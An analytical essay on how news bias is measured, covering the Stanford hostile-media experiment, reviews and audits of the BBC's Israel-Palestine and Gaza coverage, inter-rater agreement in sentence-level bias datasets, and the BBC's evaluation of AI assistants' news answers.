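Groseclose and Milyo were interested mainly in bias by omission, the choice of true facts that one side is more likely to mention. They said explicitly that they did not mean inaccuracy, and they offered "slant" as an alternative word for bias. Their example is a *New York Times* report that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people earning over $100,000. Nobody disputed the figures, but Groseclose and Milyo judged that a liberal was more likely to cite them.

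They judged what a report should have included by the average voter, as represented in Congress. They also tested a more liberal centre of 54.0, based on the Congresses of 1975 to 1994. Eighteen outlets were still left of centre, so the main finding held, but Fox News's *Special Report* dropped from fifth to fifteenth in the ranking of the most centrist outlets, even though its broadcasts were the same. They conceded that nearly all twenty outlets might count as right of centre by world opinion.

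Nyhan objects to using the political centre at all. It moves with elections, so a newspaper would have to change its sources after a large swing in Congress to stay "unbiased", and on some questions the evidence favours one side. Groseclose and Milyo had themselves considered a hypothetical case in which most of the facts show that free trade is beneficial, but liberals and moderates in Congress believe it is harmful and say so in their speeches. Under Groseclose and Milyo's definition, an unbiased journalist must then report more facts against free trade than for it. They granted that a journalist should perhaps aim first at a representative selection of all the relevant facts, but thought it nearly impossible for a researcher to establish what those facts are.

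## Coverage of Israel and the Palestinians, judged biased by both sides

Groseclose and Milyo could measure American news against the average American voter, but people who follow the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians share no such midpoint. Supporters of each side often see the same report as biased against them, a tendency psychologists call the hostile media effect. The best-known demonstration used television news of a massacre in Beirut. Reviewers of the BBC's coverage of the conflict have since reached opposite verdicts, partly because they measured different things and partly because they disagreed about what fair coverage would contain.

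### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon, after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut. In the following weeks, Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 Stanford students for *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), some through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight students called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab and 49 mixed or neutral. The pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22 per cent of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57 per cent.

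All participants watched the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in total, usually in small groups that mixed the two sides. They then filled in a questionnaire.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Focus on Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
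| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The two sides were 3.8 points apart on the overall rating. The test statistic Vallone and colleagues report implies that this gap was about 2.3 times the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the ratings within a group, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

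Part of the gap came from what the students remembered seeing. Pro-Arab students remembered more favourable than unfavourable references to Israel, and pro-Israeli students remembered the reverse. Each side also expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against it. Partisans would presumably prefer to think that neutral viewers would agree with them, so this pessimism suggests that they were sincere and not just trying to get better coverage.

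The rest of the disagreement came from different standards. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for how favourable each student thought the content was, the two sides still disagreed about whether it was fair. Lee Ross told The Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will accuse someone who says it is grey of bias. So even if a codebook helped both sides count the same favourable references, they would still disagree about how many there should have been.

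On every measure, the neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students. Vallone and colleagues advise against drawing any conclusion from this. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. Among the neutral students, only those who knew relatively little about the conflict saw a bias against Israel. Those who knew about as much as the typical partisan gave ratings midway between those of the two sides.

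On both sides, students who claimed to know more saw more bias against their own side, with a correlation of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab ones. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more can think of more facts that a fairer programme would have included. A 16-question factual quiz showed the same pattern more weakly, but the researchers set it aside because the correct answers were themselves in dispute. Students who knew more also tended to care more (the correlation was 0.74), so the experiment can't fully separate knowledge from emotion, although knowledge predicted perceived bias better.

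Partisans don't always see the media as hostile. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 per cent said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89 per cent thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, when few supporters still felt strongly, the researchers showed supporters specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. A later meta-analysis of 34 studies found a moderate effect on average, which was stronger among people more involved in the issue but appeared even when involvement was fairly low. The students in the Beirut study, some of them activists watching news of a recent massacre, were close to the extreme case.

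### The BBC's independent panel of 2006

In October 2005 the BBC's governors asked a five-member panel under Sir Quentin Thomas, a former political director in the Northern Ireland Office, to assess whether its coverage of the conflict was impartial. According to the BBC's account of the review, the panel examined programmes, visited the region and heard from witnesses and interested groups. It also drew on audience research and a content analysis, Loughborough University's *The BBC's Reporting of the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2006).

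The Loughborough researchers studied BBC television, radio and online news from August 2005 to January 2006, and commercial bulletins for part of that time. They recorded who appeared, how long each side spoke, which themes came up and which deaths the programmes reported. They kept only the variables on which raters reached a kappa of at least 0.80, a rule that favours things that are easy to count. Nobody rated impartiality itself, because the researchers considered it a contested concept and left that judgement to the panel.

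Israelis made 49 per cent of the appearances on BBC news programmes and Palestinians 32 per cent. On Radio 4's *Today*, Israelis had 57 per cent of the quotation time and Palestinians 20 per cent, but on BBC1's 10pm news, Palestinians had 44 per cent and Israelis 32 per cent.

The choice of months could reverse such figures. Over the full six months, Israelis made 53 per cent of the appearances on BBC1's 6pm news and Palestinians 34 per cent. The researchers also used a shorter period, starting in October, to compare the BBC with commercial channels. It left out Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in August but included the Palestinian elections in January. In that period, Palestinians made 46 per cent of the appearances on the same programme and Israelis 38 per cent.

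The medium mattered just as much in the reporting of deaths. From October to January, Palestinians killed 19 Israelis and Israelis killed 70 Palestinians. In the shorter sample from those months, the BBC's broadcast programmes mentioned 39 Israeli deaths and 10 Palestinian ones, with a death counted again each time a programme reported it. The BBC's website mentioned 42 Israeli deaths and 56 Palestinian ones. Relative to the number of people killed, an Israeli death got about 14 times as many mentions as a Palestinian death on air, but fewer than three times as many online. Broadcasters generally reported attacks that killed several Israelis and ignored those that killed one, so the scale of an attack seems to have influenced their choices more than the victims' nationality. But they also passed over most Israeli raids that killed Palestinians. A viewer who relied on the bulletins could have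 concluded that the violence consisted mainly of Palestinian attacks.

Conger reported in *Independent study criticizes failure to describe attacks on Israeli civilians as 'terrorism'* that the panel found little to suggest "systematic or deliberate bias". But the panel concluded that BBC output did not consistently give a full and fair account and was in that sense misleading. Ynet's *Panel* reported that panel members saw stronger evidence of bias in favour of Israel than in favour of the Palestinians. Each side could find support in the result. Conger's article in *The Jerusalem Post* emphasised the panel's criticism of the BBC for avoiding the word "terrorism", while *The Irish Times* emphasised the BBC's failure to convey the hardship of life under occupation.

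BBC News management welcomed the finding of no deliberate or systematic bias, according to Press Gazette. Audiences had also perceived the coverage as unbiased, but many admitted they did not understand the conflict. Their approval is weak evidence, since people who don't know what a report has left out can't object to the omission.

### Two audits of the war in Gaza

The British lawyer Trevor Asserson published his audit in September 2024. It covered about nine million words of BBC output in English and Arabic, from Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 to 7 February 2024. Asserson designed and ran the research himself. Solicitors at his firm mostly worked as volunteers, and an Israeli businessman in London paid for outside lawyers and data scientists, according to The Jerusalem Post.

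Asserson told the same newspaper's podcast that the lawyers took detailed notes on how articles would affect an average audience that was fair-minded but ignorant. PPC Land reports that Asserson's team also used ChatGPT 4 to assess which side an article evoked sympathy for. Both the lawyers and the model found more sympathy for Palestinians. In English online articles, it was nearly double the sympathy for Israelis, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The team also alleged 1,553 breaches of the BBC's editorial guidelines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *BBC breaches its own editorial guidelines 1,500 times over Israel-Hamas War*.

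Agreement between the lawyers and ChatGPT makes it less likely that the result came only from the lawyers' own views, but it does not show that the articles were partial. Byline Times (2024) argued that the sympathy reflected what was happening to Palestinians under siege, and an accurate report of a war can evoke more sympathy for the side that suffers more. Like Efron with her word counts, Asserson's team needed to know what accurate coverage would have scored.

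Asserson's report describes ChatGPT as free of inherent human subjective judgement. The Media Reform Coalition's *BBC, bias and Gaza* quotes this claim and calls it naive. The coalition has a point. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, had three AI models classify the same news articles as left, right or centre, including 1,829 from the BBC on Israel and Hamas. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 consistently placed the coverage further left than Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or an older classifier built on BERT. The study doesn't directly test Asserson's figures, because those measure sympathy rather than left-right position. But if the choice of model changes the result, a single model's rating can't serve as a neutral reference.

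The BBC replied that using AI to measure impartiality in this way was "unreliable and unproven", according to Deadline, and that counting words "divorced from context" could not show whether its coverage was fair.

In June 2025 the Centre for Media Monitoring, a project of the Muslim Council of Britain, reached the opposite verdict. It analysed more than 35,000 pieces of BBC content from October 2023 to October 2024 and found the coverage "systematically biased against Palestinians", in the words of Middle East Eye's *BBC coverage of Israel's war on Gaza 'systematically biased against Palestinians'*. The Media Leader reported its finding that BBC articles gave an Israeli death 33 times as much coverage as a Palestinian one. The New Arab's *BBC gave Israeli deaths 33 times more coverage than Palestinian ones* adds that the Centre found only 0.5 per cent of articles mentioned Israel's occupation,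 its blockade of Gaza or its actions before 7 October.

Collier (2025), a critic of the centre's politics, called the headline figure misleading and the report a political document presented as data analysis. Both audits came from people with a stake in the conflict, which is a reason to check their counts but doesn't explain why the counts support opposite conclusions.

### The Prescott memo

Michael Prescott, a former external adviser to the BBC's Editorial Guidelines and Standards Committee, wrote a 19-page memo to the BBC's board about what he saw as failures of impartiality. The memo covered Gaza, transgender issues and the way the programme *Panorama* edited a speech by Donald Trump. *The Daily Telegraph* published details of the leaked memo in November 2025.

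Prescott's criticism of the Gaza coverage focused on BBC Arabic and drew on internal reviews. In July 2024 a senior World Service editor had examined BBC Arabic and found no editorial "red flags", according to The Jerusalem Post. The committee then commissioned another review from David Grossman, its senior editorial adviser, who examined coverage from May to October 2024, including 535 articles on the BBC's English-language website. Prescott concluded that BBC Arabic had minimised Israeli suffering in how it presented stories. He wrote that it left children's deaths out of its report of one attack and the next day published claims that Israel had faked the attack.

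The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of BBC News resigned on 9 November, according to Reuters' *What are the key claims made in the leaked internal BBC memo?* (2025), and Trump threatened to sue for a billion dollars. The resignations don't show that Prescott was right about the Gaza coverage, because the edited speech was a large part of the scandal. Middle East Eye's *Why Michael Prescott's BBC memo was misguided on Israel-Palestine* accused him of omissions and errors.

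The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, accepted that there had been editorial failings. When MPs questioned him on 24 November, he conceded that the BBC had been too slow to respond over the Trump edit but rejected claims that members of its board were undermining its impartiality, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *World News November 24 2025* (2025). The BBC reported that Prescott told the same hearing he did not think the corporation was institutionally biased. But he also said that BBC Arabic had "systemic issues" that a change of editors would not fix, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2025). The BBC was by then looking for a new editor for the service. On 5 January 2026 the BBC sent the MPs a follow-up email, which the Culture, Media and Sport Committee published on 13 January.

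| Reviewer | Material | Raters | Main yardstick | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas panel, 2006 | BBC news, including a six-month count | University researchers, then five panel members | A full and fair account | No systematic bias, but incomplete and misleading |
| Asserson, 2024 | About 9 million words over four months | Lawyers and ChatGPT | Sympathy for each side; BBC guidelines | Biased against Israel |
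| Centre for Media Monitoring, 2025 | Over 35,000 items from one year | The centre's researchers | Coverage per death; historical context | Biased against Palestinians |
| Prescott, 2025 | Internal reviews, one covering May to October 2024 | BBC editorial staff | BBC editorial standards | Systemic problems at BBC Arabic |

### Equal time, events or evidence

Much of the conflict between the two Gaza audits is about the baseline, the coverage that an impartial newsroom would have produced. Choudhury reports in *BBC accused of 'systematic bias', in Gaza coverage* that the war killed 34 times as many Palestinians as Israelis over the year that the Centre for Media Monitoring studied. If each Israeli death got 33 times the coverage of a Palestinian death, the two sides' deaths got nearly the same amount of coverage in total (34 ÷ 33 is about 1.03). Someone who believes that each side should get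 equal time would call that almost perfect balance, while someone who believes that coverage should be proportional to events would call it an enormous bias.

AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025), in *Media Coverage of War Victims*, found a similar pattern by another method. They used a language model to sort references to civilians in more than 14,000 articles from the BBC, CNN, *The New York Times* and Al Jazeera English. The BBC published about as many stories about Israeli casualties as about Palestinian ones, though there were about 20 Palestinian casualties for every Israeli one. The researchers call this "equalization bias".

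Their ratio is 20 instead of 34 because they included the injured. Counting the injured in the Centre for Media Monitoring's calculation would cut its headline figure by about two-fifths, with no change in the BBC's coverage. The figure also depends on the length of the study, because if a newsroom gives the two sides' deaths equal coverage, its coverage per death will look more lopsided every month that the ratio of deaths rises.

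Coverage in proportion to events is the better standard for judging whether an audience could grasp the scale of the war, but it can't be applied mechanically. AlShebli and colleagues accept that a sudden massacre attracts more attention than a larger number of deaths spread over a year. Even Al Jazeera published only about eight stories about Palestinian casualties for each one about Israeli casualties. AlShebli and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the suddenness of an event can't justify equal coverage of the deaths of 38 Israeli children and 14,000 Palestinian children. A one-to-one ratio was therefore too low, but their argument doesn't establish what the right ratio was.

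For disputed claims, a newsroom can instead give each account space in proportion to the evidence for it. If two sides blame each other for an explosion at a hospital, equal time may mislead the audience once the evidence clearly favours one account. Jeremy Bowen, the BBC's international editor, took a similar position in answer to Asserson. He called the search for "spurious balance" entirely wrong and said the objective was the truth, according to NewsBusters' *Study Finds BBC 'Flunks Journalism 101,' Blatantly Favoring Hamas Over Israel*. An auditor who adopts this standard has to settle the facts before judging the coverage, and the partisans often disagree about those facts.

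The BBC's 2005 guidelines did not settle which coverage was impartial. The Loughborough researchers found three conflicting meanings of impartiality in them, which were treating all groups equally whatever they do, treating only significant groups equally, and treating similar acts alike whoever commits them. Many BBC reports called the people who bombed London in July 2005 "terrorists", while its journalists used "militants" for Palestinians who bombed Israeli civilians. Avoiding "terrorist" in the Palestinian case may satisfy a rule of neutrality between groups, but using it for the London bombers and not the Palestinian ones breaks the rule of treating similar acts alike.

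Williamson (2025), in *BBC Gives Israeli Deaths 33 Times More Coverage, New Study Reveals*, wrote that the Centre for Media Monitoring's findings directly contradicted Asserson's. The two verdicts conflict, but most of the measurements behind them are compatible. For example, BBC articles could have evoked more sympathy for Palestinians overall while giving each Palestinian death far less coverage.

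### The same words as evidence for both sides

The audits conflict more directly over what counts as missing context and loaded language. Asserson's team counted 283 associations of Israel with "genocide" and 19 of Hamas, and treated the gap as a sign of bias against Israel. The Centre for Media Monitoring complained that the BBC mentioned allegations of genocide too rarely and that presenters often dismissed them. South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice during the four months Asserson's team studied, so any accurate report of the hearings would have added to Israel's total. The count doesn't establish whether the BBC reported the allegation too often or too rarely.

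A reference to Gaza's "Hamas-run health ministry" could also be judged as bias against either side. Ben-Gurion University, whose data scientists worked on Asserson's report, says that the BBC referred to Hamas as a health ministry 593 times and as a terrorist organisation 409 times. Asserson's team thought this played down what Hamas is. AlShebli and colleagues count wording such as "the Hamas-controlled health ministry" as casting doubt on Palestinian deaths.

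Reviewers also disagree about what background a report should include. The Centre for Media Monitoring faulted articles for leaving out the occupation and the blockade. AlShebli and colleagues criticised Western outlets for repeatedly mentioning the 7 October attack in reports that contained no new Israeli casualties. An editor who sees that attack as the cause of the war would call it essential context.

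Comparing outlets that covered the same events is one way around the baseline problem. *Review commentary* used ITV News as a control group to examine the BBC's coverage of the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. Grossman's review allowed a similar comparison between the BBC's English and Arabic output. Such comparisons can't establish which outlet is impartial, since both may lean the same way. But if one service reports that an attack killed children and another leaves it out, a difference in events can't explain the omission. The complaint against BBC Arabic is therefore better supported on this point than a complaint based on total sympathy or total airtime.

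### Whether experts would agree more

Specialists can correct factual mistakes and notice misleading omissions that a casual viewer would miss. But a partisan who knows of more possible omissions also has more to complain about, as apparently happened among the Stanford students. Those students had rated their own knowledge and had no professional training in judging news, so the result may not apply to journalists or academics. Still, it is a reason not to assume that expertise brings the two sides closer together, including when the BBC later had its own journalists rate AI answers for impartiality.

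Asserson instructed the lawyers to judge how an article would affect an uninformed reader, which is difficult. The pro-Israeli students in 1982 thought that 68 per cent of neutral viewers would become more negative towards Israel, while the pro-Arab students thought that 37 per cent would. Legal training may teach someone to set out evidence carefully, but it gives no obvious advantage in predicting how strangers will react.

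To find out whether expertise helps, researchers would need specialists with known and opposing sympathies, along with non-specialists who hold the same views. All would rate the same reports separately, using the same codebook. If the gap between the two sides were much smaller among the specialists, that would be evidence that their knowledge helped. High agreement on a panel that leans one way would not be evidence of this. Researchers have already asked people on opposing sides to rate AI answers, but a test of expertise also has to compare specialists with non-specialists.

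The raters would also have to decide for themselves which missing facts mattered, because if a codebook required equal time, they could agree simply by following it. Researchers could add pairs of invented reports that keep the acts and the evidence the same but swap the roles of the two sides. A specialist who applies the same standard to both sides should find the same fault in both versions.

The predictions about neutral viewers are easier to test because they have a right answer. Researchers could measure the views of people who know little about the conflict before and after they watch a report, and compare the change with what each specialist predicted. If specialists from both sides predicted it accurately, that would show they could set their sympathies aside for at least that part of the judgement. They might still disagree about whether it was fair for the report to shift viewers'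 opinions in that direction.

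## Trained experts and crowd workers labelling biased sentences

It is easier to test whether expertise helps people judge bias using single sentences than using coverage of a war. Timo Spinde's group, computer scientists who build programs to detect slanted news, had crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) label 1,700 sentences from American news, and later had trained raters label the same sentences. Alpha rose from 0.21 for the crowd workers to 0.39 for the trained raters, a large improvement but still well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

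Both projects looked for bias in word choice. They counted a sentence as impartial if its wording did not slant the reader's view, regardless of what the article left out.

### Recruiting and training the raters

The crowd-labelled set comes from *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), which used sentences from eight outlets, ranging from AlterNet on the left to Breitbart on the right. The researchers recruited 784 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read instructions with examples, had to pass a control question, and judged 20 sentences each. Ten workers judged each sentence.

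Spinde concluded that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions (*An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias*, 2021). Changing the recruitment platform did not help. When workers on another site, Prolific, labelled 100 of the sentences for *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021), their alpha was 0.144.

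The group then built BABE, short for "Bias Annotations By Experts". *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) defines an expert as someone with at least six months' experience in the field of media bias and enough training to recognise biased wording and take a neutral viewpoint. The eight people hired were experts in this labelling task rather than in journalism or politics. They were master's students in data science, computer science, psychology or intercultural communication, with grades in the top fifth.

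During each rater's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss labels that the raters had handed in beforehand. The researchers used these discussions to refine the codebook. They kept labels only if the rater could give reasons for them, and discarded all of one rater's work. All eight raters labelled the original 1,700 sentences, and five of them labelled 2,000 more. They labelled about 40 sentences an hour and earned €15 an hour.

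The codebook, the Media Bias Project's *Annotation Manual Expert Dataset*, covers two kinds of loaded wording. One is a slanted name or description, such as "illegal aliens" instead of "illegal immigrants". The other is wording that makes a statement seem more or less believable, such as "he realized", which implies that what follows is true. Raters were not to flag a sentence just because it was false or mentioned a controversial subject.

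Some of the manual's neutral alternatives are open to dispute. It replaces "abortionists" with "abortion-right activists", who are different people, and leaves in place the accusation that they "prey on desperate people". It also changes "there may be a humanitarian crisis" at the border to "there is a humanitarian crisis". Someone who doubted there was a crisis would call the second version the slanted one. Raters who learn these examples will agree more often, but they will also have learned the manual's judgments about what is contested.

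### What training changed

| The same 1,700 sentences | Crowd workers | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Alpha, biased or not | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Alpha, factual, opinionated or mixed | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Sentences labelled biased | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Sentences with a tied vote | 8.8% | 9.1% |

If about half of the votes were "biased", two raters voting at random would disagree on half the sentences. An alpha of 0.21 then means that two crowd workers disagreed on about 40 per cent of the sentences, and an alpha of 0.39 means that two trained raters disagreed on about 30 per cent, so training removed roughly a quarter of the disagreement. The trained raters' alpha could well be lower on ordinary news, because the researchers hand-picked the sentences to include many biased ones.

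The trained raters also flagged fewer sentences as biased, 44 per cent compared with the crowd's 60 per cent. Spinde and colleagues say that the trained raters' labels capture bias better, but their evidence is that these raters agreed with one another more. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training, because the students were a more select group, worked from a longer codebook and had to defend their labels. An earlier study suggests that the instructions may matter as much as the raters. Lazaridou, Löser and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Biased News Articles Leveraging Multiple Human Annotations*, defined a biased article as one that leans towards or against a person or opinion through one-sided, misleading or unfair judgements. A first group of crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.21, journalists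 then reached 0.59, and a second crowd reached 0.66.

Lazaridou and colleagues think the rise may have come from improving their instructions between rounds. For example, they found that they had to tell raters explicitly not to count a toxic statement against the reporter who quoted it. Efron's word count did not make this distinction. The comparison between crowds and journalists is rough, since the crowds scored articles from 1 to 5 while the journalists marked biased or unbiased passages, but it does not suggest that only professionals can do the work.

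Longer instructions alone do not ensure that raters agree. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), participants rated articles on a six-point scale using various definitions of bias. Among people using the same definition, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.40 when the definition was long and 0.35 when it was short. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias and 0.39 for all types of bias together.

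Agreement also depends on which raters work together. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same codebook, mainly because of who had rated each batch. This makes it hard to judge the effect of experience from a few raters. Three researchers who marked biased words for *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) had an alpha of 0.47, and the two most experienced had 0.61. The paper attributes the higher alpha to their experience, but in any group of three, some pair will agree more than the group as a whole.

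Regular meetings may raise agreement too. For *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers labelled news texts about Israel and Gaza, counting a text as unbiased if it represented all sides fairly and avoided loaded language. They labelled separately, met weekly to settle hard cases, and reached a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68. A new group using only the codebook might agree less.

### From split votes to single labels

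In BABE, the Reuters headline "Biden rejects Trump claim that COVID-19 vaccine is imminent" has the final label "non-biased", but at least two raters marked "claim" as a biased word. Their choice follows the codebook, which lists "claim" among the words that make readers more sceptical of a statement. But the headline reports a dispute over whether the statement was true, so a rater could reasonably find the word accurate. Training gave all the raters the same rule but did not settle whether it applied to this headline.

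Another Reuters sentence describes Donald Trump as "a man some white nationalists praise as helping advance their movement". A majority of raters called it biased, but too few marked any single word for that word to count as biased. They also reached no majority on whether the sentence was factual, opinionated or mixed. Perhaps they objected to the association with white nationalists, which a codebook about wording can't easily capture.

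Spinde and colleagues labelled each sentence by majority vote. With eight raters, a sentence needed at least five votes to count as biased, and a four-four tie was labelled "no agreement". The larger set of 3,700 sentences had five raters each, so ties were impossible and that label was not needed. Agreement between raters was hardly higher in the larger set, with an alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.39 in the smaller one.

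The final labels don't show how often raters disagreed. When five raters split three to two, six of the ten pairs of raters disagree, which is the maximum. An alpha of 0.40, with votes divided about evenly overall, means roughly 30 per cent of all pairs disagreed, so at least half the sentences must have had one or more dissenters. A model trained only on the final labels would treat a three-two verdict and a unanimous one alike.

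Discussion can also hide dissent. The three researchers who marked words for *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* disagreed about one statement on abortion. One marked "on abortion rights", while the other two marked "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling". After talking it over, all three accepted the majority's choice. They settled 97 words this way, compared with 119 that all three had marked from the start.

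### What averaging several raters achieves

Organisations often answer low agreement by adding raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the formula, each rating is the sum of a component shared by all raters and the rater's own error. If r is 0.4, the shared component accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in one person's ratings and error for 60 per cent. Averaging five ratings leaves the shared variance at 0.40 but cuts the error variance to 0.60 ÷ 5, or 0.12, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.77. With nine raters it is about 0.86.

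Alpha approximates r. By this calculation, the average of six trained raters with an alpha of 0.4 would have a reliability of 0.80, while crowd workers with an alpha of 0.21 would need a group of about 15 to match it. The average of the ten crowd workers who judged each sentence in MBIC was about as reliable as that of four trained raters. Raters with a low alpha can therefore still produce a reliable average. But the figure of 0.77 applies to the share of five raters who flagged a sentence, and reducing that share to a yes or no loses some information.

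The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. When raters share a political lean, their errors are correlated, as the cyclists' were on the congestion charge panel, and the formula counts the lean as reliable measurement.

Suppose half of the 40 per cent that raters have in common comes from the wording and half from their political lean. The average of four like-minded raters will have a reliability of about 0.73, but only 36 per cent of the variation in that average will come from the wording. Adding more raters with the same lean cannot raise that share above 50 per cent. Replacing two of the four with people who have an equal and opposite lean lowers the average correlation between raters from 0.40 to 0.13, but it also cancels the leans, so 57 per cent of the variation in the average comes from the wording. The mixed panel is therefore a better measure despite its lower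 agreement, as long as the right answer lies midway between the two sides.

The crowd's labels show signs of such a lean. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that 44.3 per cent of the workers were on the left, 26.7 per cent on the right and 29.1 per cent in the centre. Spinde and colleagues found that workers with similar politics agreed more, especially liberals, although the instructions were to put personal preferences aside. For the trained raters, the BABE paper concedes that nobody can guarantee an expert's neutrality but assumes that experts can largely set their views aside, which their alpha of 0.39 does not support.

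### Texts that divide people and AI models alike

Low agreement is common in the study of political texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. All three were doctoral students, and they separately labelled 100 texts for each task. Alpha was below 0.4 on seven of the tasks and above 0.667 on only three.

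| What raters looked for | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Some of the agreement values are low because few texts mentioned the topic, as with commercial issues. Rarity does not explain the low value for emotive rhetoric, where raters agreed barely more often than coin tosses would. None of the tasks measured impartiality, but judging whether a speech is emotive raises similar problems of tone.

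The three raters had no training and did not discuss cases, so a trained team would probably have done better. But when they used another study's codebook to look for nostalgic rhetoric, their alpha was 0.55, almost the same as the original raters' 0.56.

They also gave the 14 tasks to 13 AI models released between May 2024 and April 2026. On the seven tasks where people agreed more with each other (average alpha 0.61), all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with people. On the other seven, where people averaged only 0.28, those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. An automated judge can therefore agree with human raters as much as they agree with each other and still be unreliable when the raters' own agreement is low.

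The models also had trouble with the same texts as the human raters. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third rater 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed, and 66 per cent when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to ambiguous texts and codebooks than to careless raters or weak models. To test this, they rewrote the codebook for one task, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three raters rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The raters had written the new rules and seen the texts before, which may have helped, but the paper reports that the clearer codebook also improved crowd workers' labels.

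Experts with subject knowledge still often disagreed on hard cases. Five political scientists with relevant doctorates labelled texts from two of the tasks. They agreed 93 per cent of the time on texts that were easy for the AI models, and 60 per cent on texts the models had disagreed on. Crowd workers agreed with one another only 60 per cent of the time on the easy texts and 66 per cent on the hard ones. The samples were small, with 20 texts per task, but the results suggest that expertise and care mainly prevent mistakes on clear cases. This could also explain why BABE's training raised alpha but left about 9 per cent of sentences tied.

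Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three AI models to rate the political bias and credibility of 47 American and German news outlets. They compared the models' ratings with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys that report each political camp's opinion separately. All three models matched the experts closely and the public less well. For American outlets, they came closest to the views of people on the centre-left.

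The models' agreement with the experts is weak evidence that either group is impartial. The models may have learned the experts' ratings in training, and one model's explanations sometimes mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check. Wenzel Neves and colleagues also used the expert ratings as the standard of accuracy, so a model that shared any lean in those ratings would be scored as correct. The models' resemblance to centre-left opinion could mean that they share that camp's bias, or that its members judge outlets more as the experts do. Telling which is true would require a measure of the outlets' reporting that did not come from the experts, the camps or the models.

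## Journalists rating AI answers for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union

Rating a whole AI answer about the news is harder than labelling a single sentence for loaded words. BBC journalists rated whole answers in December 2024, and 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters did so in the summer of 2025. They found many errors that anyone can confirm by opening the article an answer cites. Their ratings are a much weaker guide to how often the answers lacked impartiality, because the broadcasters published no agreement coefficient and stopped asking about impartiality directly in the second round.

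### The BBC's first round

The BBC took 100 questions, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", from topics that people had searched for on Google over the previous year. Its researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the study.

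Forty-five BBC journalists rated the answers, each taking questions in their own field. The researchers removed the assistants' names and shuffled the order of the answers. The journalists judged each answer on seven criteria: accuracy, attribution of sources, impartiality, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation, context, and how well the answer represented BBC content. For each, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

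The impartiality question was "How impartial is the response as an answer to the question?" Raters had a written guide and a video briefing, but the BBC did not include either in its report, so outsiders can't tell which definition of impartiality the raters used. It did define editorialisation, as inserting comments and descriptions that the facts in the source do not support, but the question about it covered only editorialisation attributed to the BBC.

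Raters found a significant issue of some kind in 51 per cent of answers. The counts for impartiality and editorialisation were much lower.

| Assistant (December 2024) | Answers in the tables | Impartiality: significant | Impartiality: some | Editorialisation: significant | Editorialisation: some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 84 | 10 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
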